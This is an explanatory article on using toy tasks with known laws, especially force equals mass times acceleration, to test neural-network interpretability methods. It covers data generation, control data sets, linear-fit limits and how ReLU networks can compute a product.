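# Toy physics tasks such as force equals mass times acceleration as tests of interpretability methods

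## Why researchers test interpretability methods on equations they already know

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and training on examples sets the constants in those steps, called weights. People design the training but do not write the computation it produces (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

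Toy physics tasks let researchers test interpretability methods on problems with known answers. A toy task is a small synthetic problem whose generating rule the researcher chose. For example, a researcher trains a small network on numbers that obey a familiar law, such as force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), then checks whether an interpretability method gives an account of the network that fits the law. The law serves as ground truth, which the researcher can use to judge whether the method's claims are right or wrong.

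### The missing ground truth in large models

Suppose researchers use an interpretability method and conclude that a group of units in a large language model adds two numbers. They can't look up whether this is true, because nobody has a list of what the model's units do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often struggle to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, and point to "interpretability illusions", convincing explanations that later turned out to be false.

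When researchers lack ground truth, they often judge an explanation by its fidelity, the degree to which it reproduces the model's outputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, argue that explanations with similar fidelity scores can contradict one another. They cite a review that counts more than 400 evaluation metrics, which suggests that researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria.

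When a network's outputs follow a known law, researchers can easily show that an interpretability method has produced a false claim about the network. For example, if the outputs follow F = ma, the claim that each extra unit of acceleration always adds the same amount to the output must be wrong, because that amount depends on the mass.

Knowing the law behind the data doesn't tell researchers how a network computes its output. F = ma fixes the correct output for every input, but several different internal computations could produce that output. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence allows only one explanation of the network's computation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate the rule behind the data from the inputs that influence a model's prediction, because a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes the related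 point about scientific discovery that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world.

Sharkey and colleagues describe a stricter test that uses networks whose weights people wrote by hand or compiled from a short program, so the researcher knows the inner workings as well as the task. But these networks aren't trained, and a method that works on their tidy weights may fail on weights produced by training. Researchers who use the F = ma task accept some uncertainty about the inner workings so that they can test methods on a network that learned its own solution.

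### The F = ma task

The network receives two numbers, a mass m and an acceleration a, and returns an estimate of the force. For the inputs 2 and 3, the right answer is 6. The researcher can generate as many examples as the experiment needs.

A typical network for a task of this size has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 32 units each. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses that design for a synthetic task with two factors, shape and colour. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. With two inputs, one output and an added constant at every unit, the network has 1,185 adjustable numbers.

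Training starts from random weights. For a batch of examples the computer works out the average squared error,

L = average of (network output − m × a)²,

and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this with new batches until the error stops falling. Nothing in the procedure mentions multiplication. The network only ever gets pairs of inputs and a penalty for wrong answers.

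The choice of examples matters as much as the network. The marginal distribution of mass is the distribution of masses, ignoring acceleration. The joint distribution covers both variables, including any tendency for large masses to come with small accelerations.

The F = ma task does not seem to come from any one paper. The published evidence comes from similar tasks, in which networks do multiplication or other arithmetic, or predict pendulums, orbits or radar signals.

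### What the methods measure

Activations are the numbers a network computes in its inner layers for a given input. In the network above, each pair of mass and acceleration produces 64 activations, 32 per hidden layer. Networks often spread a quantity over many units, so the network may not have one unit for mass and another for acceleration. Networks may also represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

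A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives the formula for physical quantities such as the magnitude of a force. The prediction is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a fitted weight, plus a constant. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction explains, with 1 for a perfect fit. In the F = ma network, a probe for mass with an R² near 1 in the second hidden layer would show that the mass can still be read linearly from that layer's activations.

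In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations during a run and observes how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the replacement values come from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might claim that certain activations encode the mass. One run has mass 2 and acceleration 3, another has mass 5 and acceleration 7, and the researcher copies the supposed mass activations from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the output should change from 6 to 15, which is the new mass times the old acceleration. Because the law is known, the researcher can calculate this value in advance, and it differs from both original outputs (6 and 35).

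An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. Barez and colleagues note that such scores indicate which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. If the mass is 3 and the acceleration is 4, the method has to divide a force of 12 between the two inputs, even though neither produces any force without the other. *AICO* (2025) similarly tests importance scores on a formula with 19 inputs. Seven of them have no effect, and several of the rest appear only inside products or other nonlinear terms.

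A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given computation. For F = ma, the claim might be that 10 of the 64 hidden units do the multiplication. One test is to fix the other 54 at their average values and see whether the output still follows m × a.

### Why a product, and how much physics

If the law were F = m + a, a network could compute force as a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. Any number of purely linear layers could produce the same answer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The network would therefore contain little for a circuit-finding method to find.

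In force equals mass times acceleration, the effect of acceleration depends on the mass. One more unit of acceleration adds 2 to the force when the mass is 2, and 5 when the mass is 5. A linear formula cannot do this because it gives each input a fixed weight, so a network needs its nonlinear steps to compute the product. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that ReLU networks can approximate the product of two bounded numbers to any desired accuracy. The part of an output that cannot be written as a sum of separate effects of the inputs is called the interaction, and m × a is about the simplest rule that has one. When the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, the product is the logical AND, which *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies in a one-layer ReLU network.

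How well a linear formula approximates m × a depends on the data, even though the equation stays the same. If masses and accelerations vary independently and evenly between 1 and 3, the best linear approximation is 2m + 2a − 4, which is never off by more than 1 and has an R² of 0.96. If both inputs instead vary evenly from −1 to 1, the best linear formula explains none of the variation in m × a (R² = 0).

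The network receives numbers without units or names, so the same training data could represent voltage as current times resistance, or the area of a rectangle. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2026 paper on terminology, defines interpretability by the form of the model, regardless of the data or the subject. Calling a multiplication task "physics" therefore changes nothing by itself, and any physical content has to come from the numbers. Masses are positive while accelerations can have either sign, so the two inputs in a realistic data set have different ranges, which need not be true of an abstract product. Reversing the acceleration should exactly reverse the force, which gives researchers a symmetry to check. Measured data would also include noise and reflect the limits of instruments, so researchers would no longer fully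 know the exact rule behind the numbers.

### SciNet and the turn to small arithmetic tasks

*Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), a particle physics paper, studied networks that distinguish top quarks from their hypothetical partners, top squarks. It first tested its interpretability method on a toy task, using a network that had learned from a million pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 to tell whether their product was negative. Two of the network's early units seemed to compute something like x + y and y − x.

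The better-known predecessor is SciNet, a neural network introduced in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (Iten, Metger et al., 2020). Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, called the latent representation. Its decoder takes these numbers and a question, and produces an answer. For example, the observations might be the first seconds of a particle's path at constant speed, and the question might be where the particle will be at a later time. The latent representation would then need to contain only the starting position and speed. Because the decoder gets information about the observations only through this bottleneck, the researchers could compare each latent neuron with textbook physical quantities.

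The researchers tested SciNet, a neural network, on four toy examples with simulated data. For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping factor in two separate neurons and left the unnecessary ones at zero. For two colliding particles, it used the total angular momentum. In a quantum example, the prediction error dropped once the latent layer had two neurons for one qubit and six for two qubits, the numbers that theory requires. In the last example, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and its latent neurons learned to store linear combinations of the angles as seen from the Sun. For this example, the researchers had constrained the representation to change only by the addition of a constant from one time step to the next.

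Iten and colleagues wanted a tool for discovering physics, and they used known answers to check it. They note that the match with textbook quantities assumes uncorrelated sampling, meaning that the physical parameters varied independently in the training data. This condition matters for F = ma.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, group SciNet with work that shows what a representation contains but doesn't intervene to test what the network uses. SciNet's bottleneck seems to address part of that criticism, because the decoder has no other source of information about the observations. An ordinary network with 32 units per layer may contain information that it doesn't use.

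Other interpretability researchers studied small arithmetic tasks because they wanted to work out a network's whole algorithm. The standard case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) solved it with a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Researchers knew the task completely but understood the strategy only in retrospect. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended this work to other group operations, a class of rules for combining elements of a set that includes modular addition. Researchers who know F = ma may likewise fail to foresee how a network computes it.

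Sometimes the formula suggests what to look for in the network. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained small, very sparse networks on known formulas, including the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). The expression under the root is a natural intermediate step, and one neuron held it. The network's output was close to the square root of that neuron's value. The formula m × a has no such intermediate step, so a researcher has to consider several candidates.

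### Three questions beyond accuracy

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, start with a network that already predicts a physical system accurately, in their case the radar signal of a moving person. They then ask three questions. Has the network learned the law as structured knowledge about the quantities involved? Does it use that representation in its computation, or can a probe merely decode it? Does the representation hold wherever the law holds, or only under the conditions that the training data covered? They insist that these questions are separate from one another and from the question of accuracy.

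The F = ma task shows why accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that a model has learned the law. The formula 2m + 2a − 4 would score fairly well on a test set with masses and accelerations between 1 and 3, but for a mass of 10 and an acceleration of 10 it gives 36, while the law gives 100.

A linear probe will find the force in the last hidden layer of any accurate network, because the network's output is a weighted sum of that layer. Finding it there shows only that the network is accurate, which researchers can already test by checking its output. They can learn more by probing earlier layers for quantities that only one account of how the network multiplies mass and acceleration predicts.

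To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers need to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes. Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum and found that a linear probe could read the energy from its hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. When they overwrote the energy along the probe's direction with the value from another run, the predicted next state hardly changed. Their task is not F = ma, but in any network, a researcher who relies on probes alone could find a quantity that hardly affects the output and not notice.

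A ReLU network cannot match force equals mass times acceleration over an unlimited range. Its output consists of finitely many flat pieces, so if mass and acceleration grow together without limit, the output eventually follows a straight line while m × a grows quadratically. A researcher therefore has to state the range over which the network should match the law, as Chen and colleagues did when they based theirs on the fastest motion their radar could resolve.

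## How the data are generated and the distributions matched

A network can score well on F = ma without multiplying if a weighted sum of mass and acceleration comes close to the force, as it does when both are between 1 and 3. Other shortcuts come from how the researcher pairs masses with accelerations or splits the pairs between training and testing.

### From ranges to a finished data set

The researcher first chooses a distribution for each input. Most of the tasks discussed below use a uniform distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely. The researcher then draws a mass and an acceleration for each example, usually independently, so that the mass gives no information about the acceleration.

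In data from a real experiment, mass and acceleration are often not independent. Suppose a student pushes carts of different masses with a constant force of 6. A cart of mass 2 accelerates at 3, and a cart of mass 3 accelerates at 2. Every row of the data obeys the law, but a network can fit all of them by always outputting 6.

Small samples contain chance correlations between inputs. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) tests a formula-finding method on the product x₁x₂, using only 20 random points between 1 and 5. A correlation of about 0.2 between the inputs is normal with 20 independent pairs, compared with about 0.003 with 100,000. Latin hypercube sampling helps a little by dividing each input's range into as many slices as there are points and taking one point from each slice. This evens out the marginal distributions but leaves the pairing random. *Interpretability in Symbolic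 Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) uses this sampling to pick 30 test points for each of 100 physics equations.

The computer then multiplies each pair to get the force, and the researcher may add noise to imitate measurement error. Aldeia and de França left noise out to avoid artifacts when comparing explanation methods. In the synthetic task of *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), even the true function has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the test set, which implies noisy data. Noise on the recorded mass, unlike noise on the force, gives the network a slightly wrong input, so m × a is no longer the best prediction from the numbers it gets.

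Networks tend to train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so researchers often rescale. Dividing the masses by one constant and the accelerations by another keeps the rule a product. Subtracting the mean does not. If both inputs run from 1 to 3 and the researcher subtracts 2 from each, leaving u and v, the force becomes

F = 4 + 2u + 2v + uv.

The network now has to learn a sum plus a product, so a researcher who looks for a pure product inside it is looking for the wrong formula. Logarithms change the task even more, because ln F = ln m + ln a, and a network that receives and returns logarithms only has to add.

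Finally, the researcher splits the rows into a training set, a validation set used to decide when to stop training, and a test set. In the mesomorphic network study, these have 2,000, 500 and 500 rows respectively. A random split like this one gives all three sets the same distribution, so the test set can reveal a network that has memorised its training rows, but not one that relies on a shortcut present in every row.

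### What a linear formula can explain

Let m and a be independent, with the same mean μ and the same variance σ². Write m = μ + u and a = μ + v, where u and v are deviations from the mean. Then

m × a = μ² + μu + μv + uv.

The first three terms make up a linear formula, μm + μa − μ². The last term, uv, is the whole interaction, because it averages zero at every fixed mass and at every fixed acceleration. As a result, no formula that adds a function of the mass to a function of the acceleration, whether linear or curved, can predict any of it.

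The linear terms have a variance of 2μ²σ² and the interaction has a variance of σ⁴. The linear share of the total is

R² = 2μ²σ² / (2μ²σ² + σ⁴) = 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²).

A uniform distribution of width w has a variance of w²/12. For inputs between 0 and 1, the mean μ is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so 2μ² is 6/12 and R² is 6/7. For inputs between 1 and 2, 2μ² is 54/12 and R² is 54/55. For inputs between −1 and 1, the mean is zero, so the linear terms vanish and R² is 0.

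| Range of both inputs | Best linear formula | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | m/2 + a/2 − 1/4 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 |
| 1 to 2 | 3m/2 + 3a/2 − 9/4 | 54/55 ≈ 0.982 |
| 1 to 5 | 3m + 3a − 9 | 27/29 ≈ 0.931 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.15m + 1.15a − 1.3225 | 0.9997 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratio of the mean to the spread matters, so a range of 10 to 20 gives the same R² as 1 to 2.

Small networks seem to get stuck at the linear formula. On a personal web page, nishio reports training ReLU networks on 10,000 products of two numbers between 0 and 1, with ten runs for each network size. With two hidden units, eight of the ten runs ended at an R² of 0.853 or 0.854, and with four hidden units, five did. These values are close to 6/7, so the networks had probably learned something close to m/2 + a/2 − 1/4. With 16 units, every run reached at least 0.96. The experiment is informal, but it suggests that an R² of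 0.85 on this range should not count as evidence that a network has learned to multiply.

Measurement noise can hide the small interaction between mass and acceleration. When both inputs run from 1 to 2, the interaction has a standard deviation of 1/12 and the average force is 9/4, so noise of just under 4% of the average force is as large as the interaction. The network can still learn the product from enough data, because the noise averages out, but the researcher will find it harder to tell a network that multiplies from one that adds.

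A more physical choice is a positive mass with an acceleration of either sign. If the accelerations are spread evenly around zero, the best linear formula is the average mass times the acceleration, which does not depend on the actual mass. Its R² is μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of the mass alone. For masses between 1 and 5, this is 27/31, or 0.87. Extending the masses down to zero lowers it to 3/4. Getting much lower with positive masses requires a more uneven distribution, with many small masses and a few large ones.

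### What matching is for

Two data sets can have the same marginal distributions but different joint distributions. Suppose mass and acceleration are each 1 half of the time and 2 the other half. If the researcher draws them independently, the four possible pairs are equally common, and the force is 1, 2, 2 or 4. If a mass of 1 always comes with an acceleration of 2, and a mass of 2 with an acceleration of 1, the force is always 2. If the two are always equal, the force is 1 or 4, and the formula 3m − 2 predicts it perfectly without using the acceleration.

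Matching means constructing data sets that share certain distributions, so that those distributions cannot explain a difference in results. For example, *OneWorld* (2026), a study of networks that predict how objects move, trains a network to judge whether three outcomes of pushing an object could belong to the same physical world. The outcomes come from the same hidden physical settings in half of the groups of three, and from different settings in the other half. The visible starting states match in the groups with different settings, so the network cannot infer the answer from the appearance of the scene.

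In the F = ma task, a researcher might compare a network trained on the law with one trained on something else, or performance on familiar and unfamiliar pairs. If the forces in one data set were larger, an interpretability method might pick up that difference and appear to have detected the law.

### Shuffled forces and a sum in place of the product

To make the simplest control data set, the researcher randomly reorders the column of forces and leaves the masses and accelerations in place. All three marginal distributions stay the same, as does the joint distribution of mass and acceleration, but the force no longer depends on either input. No model can do better on new rows than predicting the average force. A large network can still memorise its training rows, but any multiplication circuit that an interpretability method identifies in it is almost certainly a false positive.

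Shuffling destroys every relation between the inputs and the force, so passing this test shows only that a method can distinguish data with some relation from data with none.

A stricter control replaces the product with a sum. The researcher sorts the rows by m + a, sorts the forces separately, and assigns the forces to the rows in order, so the row with the smallest sum gets the smallest force. The new target contains the same values as the old one, so its marginal distribution is identical. But it rises with m + a, and two pairs of mass and acceleration with the same sum get practically the same target, whatever their product.

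The control works well when the inputs run from −1 to 1. The pair (−1, −1) has the highest possible product, 1, but the lowest possible sum, so the new target there is close to −1. Over the whole range, the new target is uncorrelated with the product, and a linear formula explains about 98% of the new target's variance but none of the product's.

A control based on the sum of mass and acceleration works badly when both range from 1 to 2, because sorting by the sum gives nearly the same order as sorting by the product, which is the force. For example, pairs that add up to 3 have products between 2 and 2.25, while the forces overall range from 1 to 4.

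The new target also keeps a small interaction between mass and acceleration. The mapping from sums to forces is nonlinear, so the effect of one more unit of mass still depends slightly on the acceleration. A researcher who wants no interaction can use the plain sum, but its marginal distribution will differ from that of the force.

### A checkerboard of held-out pairs

To test a network on unfamiliar pairs of mass and acceleration, the researcher can divide the range of each quantity into k equal strips and colour the resulting grid like a chessboard. Pairs in the black cells go into the training set and pairs in the white cells go into the test set. If k is even, every strip has as many black cells as white ones, so each mass and each acceleration is equally common in training and test, and only the combinations are new. If k is odd, some masses appear more often in training than others.

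The checkerboard introduces a correlation between mass and acceleration within each set. With two strips per side and the low–low and high–high cells in the training set, a heavy mass always comes with a large acceleration in training. If each variable has a range of width w, the strip midpoints are w/4 above and below the mean, so the covariance is w²/16. Dividing by the variance of w²/12 gives a correlation of 3/4 in the training set, and the correlation in the test set is −3/4. The same calculation for k strips per side gives 3/k² and −3/k². The size of the correlation is therefore 0.19 for four strips and 0.05 for eight.

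Because of this correlation, the forces in the training and test sets do not match. The average force is the mean mass times the mean acceleration, plus their covariance. For inputs between 0 and 1 and two strips per side, it is 5/16 in training and 3/16 in testing.

With inputs between −1 and 1, dividing each side into two strips is much worse, because the training set then contains only positive forces and the test set only negative ones. The formula |m| × |a| would fit the training set perfectly but get the sign wrong in every test case.

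Using more strips weakens the correlation but also makes the test easier. Each held-out cell becomes smaller and has training cells on its sides, and because the product changes smoothly, a network that fits the surrounding cells will usually predict the held-out cell well.

A different colouring of the grid avoids the correlation without requiring small cells. The researcher cuts each range into four strips, labels them +, −, −, + in order, and trains on the cells whose two labels agree. Every strip again has two training cells and two test cells. With these signs, the strip midpoints sum to zero (1 − 2 − 3 + 4 = 0), so the correlation is exactly zero and the average force is the same in both sets, although the distributions of force still differ somewhat.

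### One marginal distribution for mass, acceleration and force

In most data sets, the forces cover a wider range than the masses or the accelerations. If the two inputs, mass and acceleration, each range from 1 to 5, the force ranges from 1 to 25, so a method could distinguish the force from the inputs by the spread of its values. To prevent this, the researcher can try to give all three quantities the same marginal distribution.

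Force, mass and acceleration cannot all have the same distribution if mass and acceleration are independent and positive, unless all three are constant. Taking logarithms of F = ma gives ln F = ln m + ln a. If ln m and ln a each have finite variance V, their variances add because they are independent, so ln F has variance 2V. But if F has the same distribution as m, ln F also has variance V. Then V = 2V, so V is 0 and every mass and acceleration is the same number. Since F = ma, that number equals its own square, so it is 1.

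Correlated inputs solve the problem. Let ln m and ln a be normally distributed with mean 0, variance s² and correlation ρ. Then ln F is normal with mean 0 and variance 2s²(1 + ρ). This equals s² when ρ = −1/2. In practice, the researcher draws two independent standard normal numbers z₁ and z₂ and computes

ln m = s·z₁

ln a = s·(−z₁/2 + (√3/2)·z₂).

With s = 1, mass, acceleration and force each lie between 0.14 and 7.1 in about 95% of samples. The best linear formula explains about 37% of the variance in force.

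The distributions also match if m and a are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because their product is then +1 or −1 with equal probability too. Mass and acceleration together determine the force, but neither alone gives any information about it, and a linear function of the two explains none of its variance.

This version allows negative masses, which don't exist in physics, and has only four possible inputs, so a network can memorise the answers. But having so few inputs also lets the researcher check every one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) checked every input in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using a toy task without a product law, by listing all sequences of one to eight symbols and weighting each by its probability.

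Giving the log-normal values independent random signs combines the two versions. Mass, acceleration and force still share one distribution, the inputs take a continuous range of values, and a linear formula explains none of the variation in force. However, some masses are again negative.

Mass, acceleration and force remain dependent even when their marginal distributions are equal. In the log-normal version without signs, ln m and ln F have a correlation of 1/2, so the mass alone explains a quarter of the variance in ln F. A probe might therefore find some information about the force in activations that only encode the mass. Random signs do not change this, because the magnitudes of the mass and the force stay related. When the inputs are only +1 or −1, no two of the three quantities are related, but any two still determine the third, and matching cannot remove that dependence without breaking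 the law F = ma.

### Force or acceleration as the target

The same law gives a = F/m, so the researcher could also have the network predict the acceleration. That task is much less stable when the mass can be close to zero. With a force of 1, a mass of 0.1 gives an acceleration of 10, and a mass of 0.01 gives 100. If masses are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the force, the average acceleration is infinite, and the measured error depends mostly on the smallest mass in the sample.

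Excluding masses below 0.01 makes the average squared acceleration finite, but masses below 0.1 still contribute ten elevenths of it while making up only one eleventh of the data. A network trained on squared error would therefore mostly learn about very light objects. If force and mass both range from 1 to 2, this problem disappears, but a linear formula already explains 96% of the variance.

Alternatively, the researcher can keep the rows from the F = ma task but use force and mass as the inputs and acceleration as the output. The accelerations then stay within the range they were sampled from. However, small errors in force can still cause large errors in acceleration. At a mass of 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the force changes the acceleration by 1. The inputs are also no longer independent. When m and a run from 1 to 2, the correlation between force and mass is 0.70.

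Researchers designing neural networks for arithmetic have met the same difficulty. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, show that the output of an earlier unit for multiplication and division can explode when an input is near zero. Their own multiplication unit does not perform division. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, compared several such units and found division harder than addition, subtraction or multiplication.

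### What published tasks do

Many of the product formulas in published tasks come from *AI Feynman* (2019), which introduced a database for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. The database has 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from other textbooks. Each equation comes with 100,000 rows of data, with inputs drawn uniformly between 1 and 5. The range differs slightly for some equations, to avoid dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number. Several equations are plain products of two inputs, which a linear formula fits with an R² of 0.93.

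Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, object that these numbers have no physical meaning. Even the speed of light varies between 1 and 5. The database includes friction, F = μN, and the force on an electric charge, F = qE. Both formulas multiply two inputs between 1 and 5, so their data sets pose the same problem. About a quarter of the problems have at least one such duplicate. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) also calls the ranges unrealistic.

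Matsubara and colleagues also point out that two different laws can look alike when the data cover only narrow ranges. For example, such data cannot distinguish Einstein's rule for converting between moving observers from Galileo's older rule. In a simpler case, a product and a sum are hard to tell apart when the variables range only from 1.1 to 1.2.

Matsubara and colleagues gave their replacement data sets ranges from typical experiments, and often a log-uniform distribution, which gives each factor of ten the same share of the data. The friction coefficient and the normal force both follow this distribution from 0.01 to 1. The formula for R² then gives about 0.60, so the interaction makes up 40% of the variance rather than 7%. They also made versions with dummy variables. In a friction experiment, these might be the contact area and the velocity, which are easy to measure but do not enter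 the law.

Work on arithmetic networks more often tests outside the training range. Madsen and Johansen gave their networks 100 numbers between 1 and 2, and the target was the product of two sums over overlapping parts of the list. The test numbers ran from 2 to 6. Adding up many numbers evens out their variation, so if each sum covers 25 numbers, a linear formula explains more than 99.9% of the variance in training. Madsen and Johansen judged success by error on the test range rather than by R². The error had to be below that of a nearly perfect solution, which a linear formula cannot achieve. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on a narrow range and tests on a wider one. For sin(x)cos(y), for example, it trains on 0 to 1 and tests on 0 to 3.

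Mistry and colleagues found that papers in this field used different ranges for supposedly the same task, so their results were not comparable. They proposed a simpler test with two inputs and nine training ranges, each paired with a test range outside it. This test is very close to the F = ma task. Its data are plain numbers, but they mention force = mass × acceleration as an example of a calculation whose parts should be easy to interpret.

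A linear formula predicts the product with an R² of 54/55 on six of the nine ranges, such as 1 to 2 and −20 to −10, and with an R² of 0.9997 on two others, 1.1 to 1.2 and −1.2 to −1.1. On the remaining range, −2 to 2, its R² is 0. The first eight ranges are therefore poor choices for checking an interpretability method on the training data alone. *Can I trust you more?* (2018), which tests methods for explaining interactions, draws the inputs of its synthetic functions from −1 to 1, where a product of two inputs would consist entirely of interaction.

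## How a neural network can multiply two numbers

A standard network has no step that multiplies one input by another, so it has to build m × a from weighted sums passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. It can do this in several ways, each of which produces different values in the hidden layers. The examples below use a mass of 3 and an acceleration of 2, so the right answer is 6.

### Sums, differences and squares

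The quarter-square formula turns a product into a difference of two squares:

ma = ((m + a)² − (m − a)²) / 4.

The product ma equals ((m + a)² − (m − a)²)/4. For 3 and 2, this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. If the hidden units squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU, two would be enough. One would take m + a and the other m − a, with output weights of 1/4 and −1/4. The result would be exact for all numbers, including zero and negative ones. A similar identity, ma = ((m + a)² − m² − a²)/2, uses three squares and gives (25 − 9 − 4)/2 = 6 for the same numbers.

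In the two-unit version, the hidden activations are 25 and 1. A linear probe can recover m² + a² from them exactly, because it is half their sum, which here is 13. But if both inputs vary evenly from −1 to 1, a linear probe for mass has an R² of 0, because reversing the signs of both inputs leaves both activations unchanged. A researcher who relied on that probe would conclude that the hidden layer has no information about the mass, although the network multiplies perfectly.

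### Four smooth units

Few networks use squaring units, but any smooth curve that isn't a straight line looks like a parabola from close up. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use this to multiply with four hidden units. Near zero, a smooth activation function s is approximately

s(z) ≈ s(0) + s′(0)z + s″(0)z²/2.

Adding s(z) and s(−z) cancels the linear term and leaves a constant plus s″(0)z². Doing this for z = m + a and z = m − a, and subtracting, cancels the constant too:

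[s(m + a) + s(−m − a) − s(m − a) − s(a − m)] / (4s″(0)) ≈ ma.

If the activation function is straight at zero, as the sigmoid is, adding a constant to each unit's input moves the calculation to a point where the function bends.

The approximation is good only for small inputs. With softplus, s(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU with s″(0) = 1/4, the formula gives 3.39 for 3 and 2, far from the correct product of 6. If the network divides both inputs by 10 and multiplies the result by 100, it gets 5.94. Dividing by 100 and multiplying by 10,000 gives 5.999. Lin and colleagues note that training cannot produce arbitrarily large weights, but that scaling by a factor of about 10 works reasonably well.

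They also prove that a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, or four units for two numbers. Two squaring units are enough because a square has no linear term to cancel. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that four units also suffice with GELU, another smooth variant of ReLU, and that the weights need to grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

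With softplus and inputs divided by 10, the four activations for 3 and 2 are 0.974, 0.474, 0.744 and 0.644. Adding the first two and subtracting the others leaves 0.059, which the output weights multiply by 100. An intervention that changes just one activation by 0.01 therefore changes the predicted force by 1. Because s(z) − s(−z) equals z for softplus, a linear probe can also recover m + a and m − a exactly from the four activations, and therefore the mass and the acceleration.

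### The same formula with ReLU

ReLU has a corner at zero and is straight everywhere else, so s″(0) does not exist. ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is the absolute value |z|, and the four units together compute

|m + a| − |m − a|.

For 3 and 2, this is 5 − 1 = 4. For positive inputs it equals twice the smaller number, so raising the mass from 3 to 300 would still give 4. Scaling the inputs doesn't help, because dividing them by 10 just divides the result by 10.

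Dividing this expression by two gives the exact product when each input is −1, 0 or 1. *A Toy Model of Universality* gives a similar four-unit formula for these values, and a machine-learning course sets the same problem as homework in *Can neural networks multiply?*. A network trained only on inputs of +1 and −1 can therefore multiply those values correctly with a mechanism that fails on 3 × 2.

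To multiply over a continuous range, a ReLU network needs many units with different thresholds. A unit that computes ReLU(z − t) is zero until z reaches t and then rises in a straight line, so adding it to the output changes the slope at t. With thresholds a distance h apart, the units can approximate z² with straight segments that meet the curve at every threshold. Each segment's slope is 2h greater than the last, so every unit gets the same weight, 2h. The network approximates (m + a)² and (m − a)² this way, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by 4.

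Each segment lies above the parabola, by at most h²/4 in the middle. This is the standard error formula for straight-line interpolation, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also applies to x². Both squares come out too large, if anything, so the errors partly cancel in the subtraction. In the worst case one square is exact and the other is off by h²/4. After the division by 4, the product is off by at most

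h²/16.

With h = 1/4, the largest error is 1/256, or about 0.004. For 3 and 2, the answer is exact because their sum, 5, and their difference, 1, both fall on thresholds. For 3.0625 and 1.9375, the difference is 1.125, which falls in the middle of a segment, so the network outputs 5.9297 instead of 5.9336.

Dividing the error by four takes about twice as many units. If both inputs range from 1 to 5, then m + a and m − a each span an interval of length 8, and placing thresholds 1/4 apart takes 63 units in one layer, including one for the linear part. A layer of 32 units is enough for thresholds 1/2 apart, which give an error of at most 1/64.

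With extra layers, a network needs far fewer units to reach a given accuracy. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) approximates x² between 0 and 1 using a tent-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g again in the next layer doubles the number of peaks. The approximation starts from x and subtracts g(x)/4, then g(g(x))/16, and so on. For x = 0.6, this gives 0.4, 0.375 and 0.3625 after one, two and three layers, and the true square is 0.36. Each layer divides the largest possible error by four, so three layers of a few units each reduce it from 1/4 to 1/256.

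These results show which weights would work, but training may not find them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on x², with three runs at each of eight widths. The largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times the smallest error possible with the same number of straight pieces. In another test, they kept the width at 12 units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of corners in the fitted curve rose only from 10 to 12, so more data mostly helped the network place its corners better.

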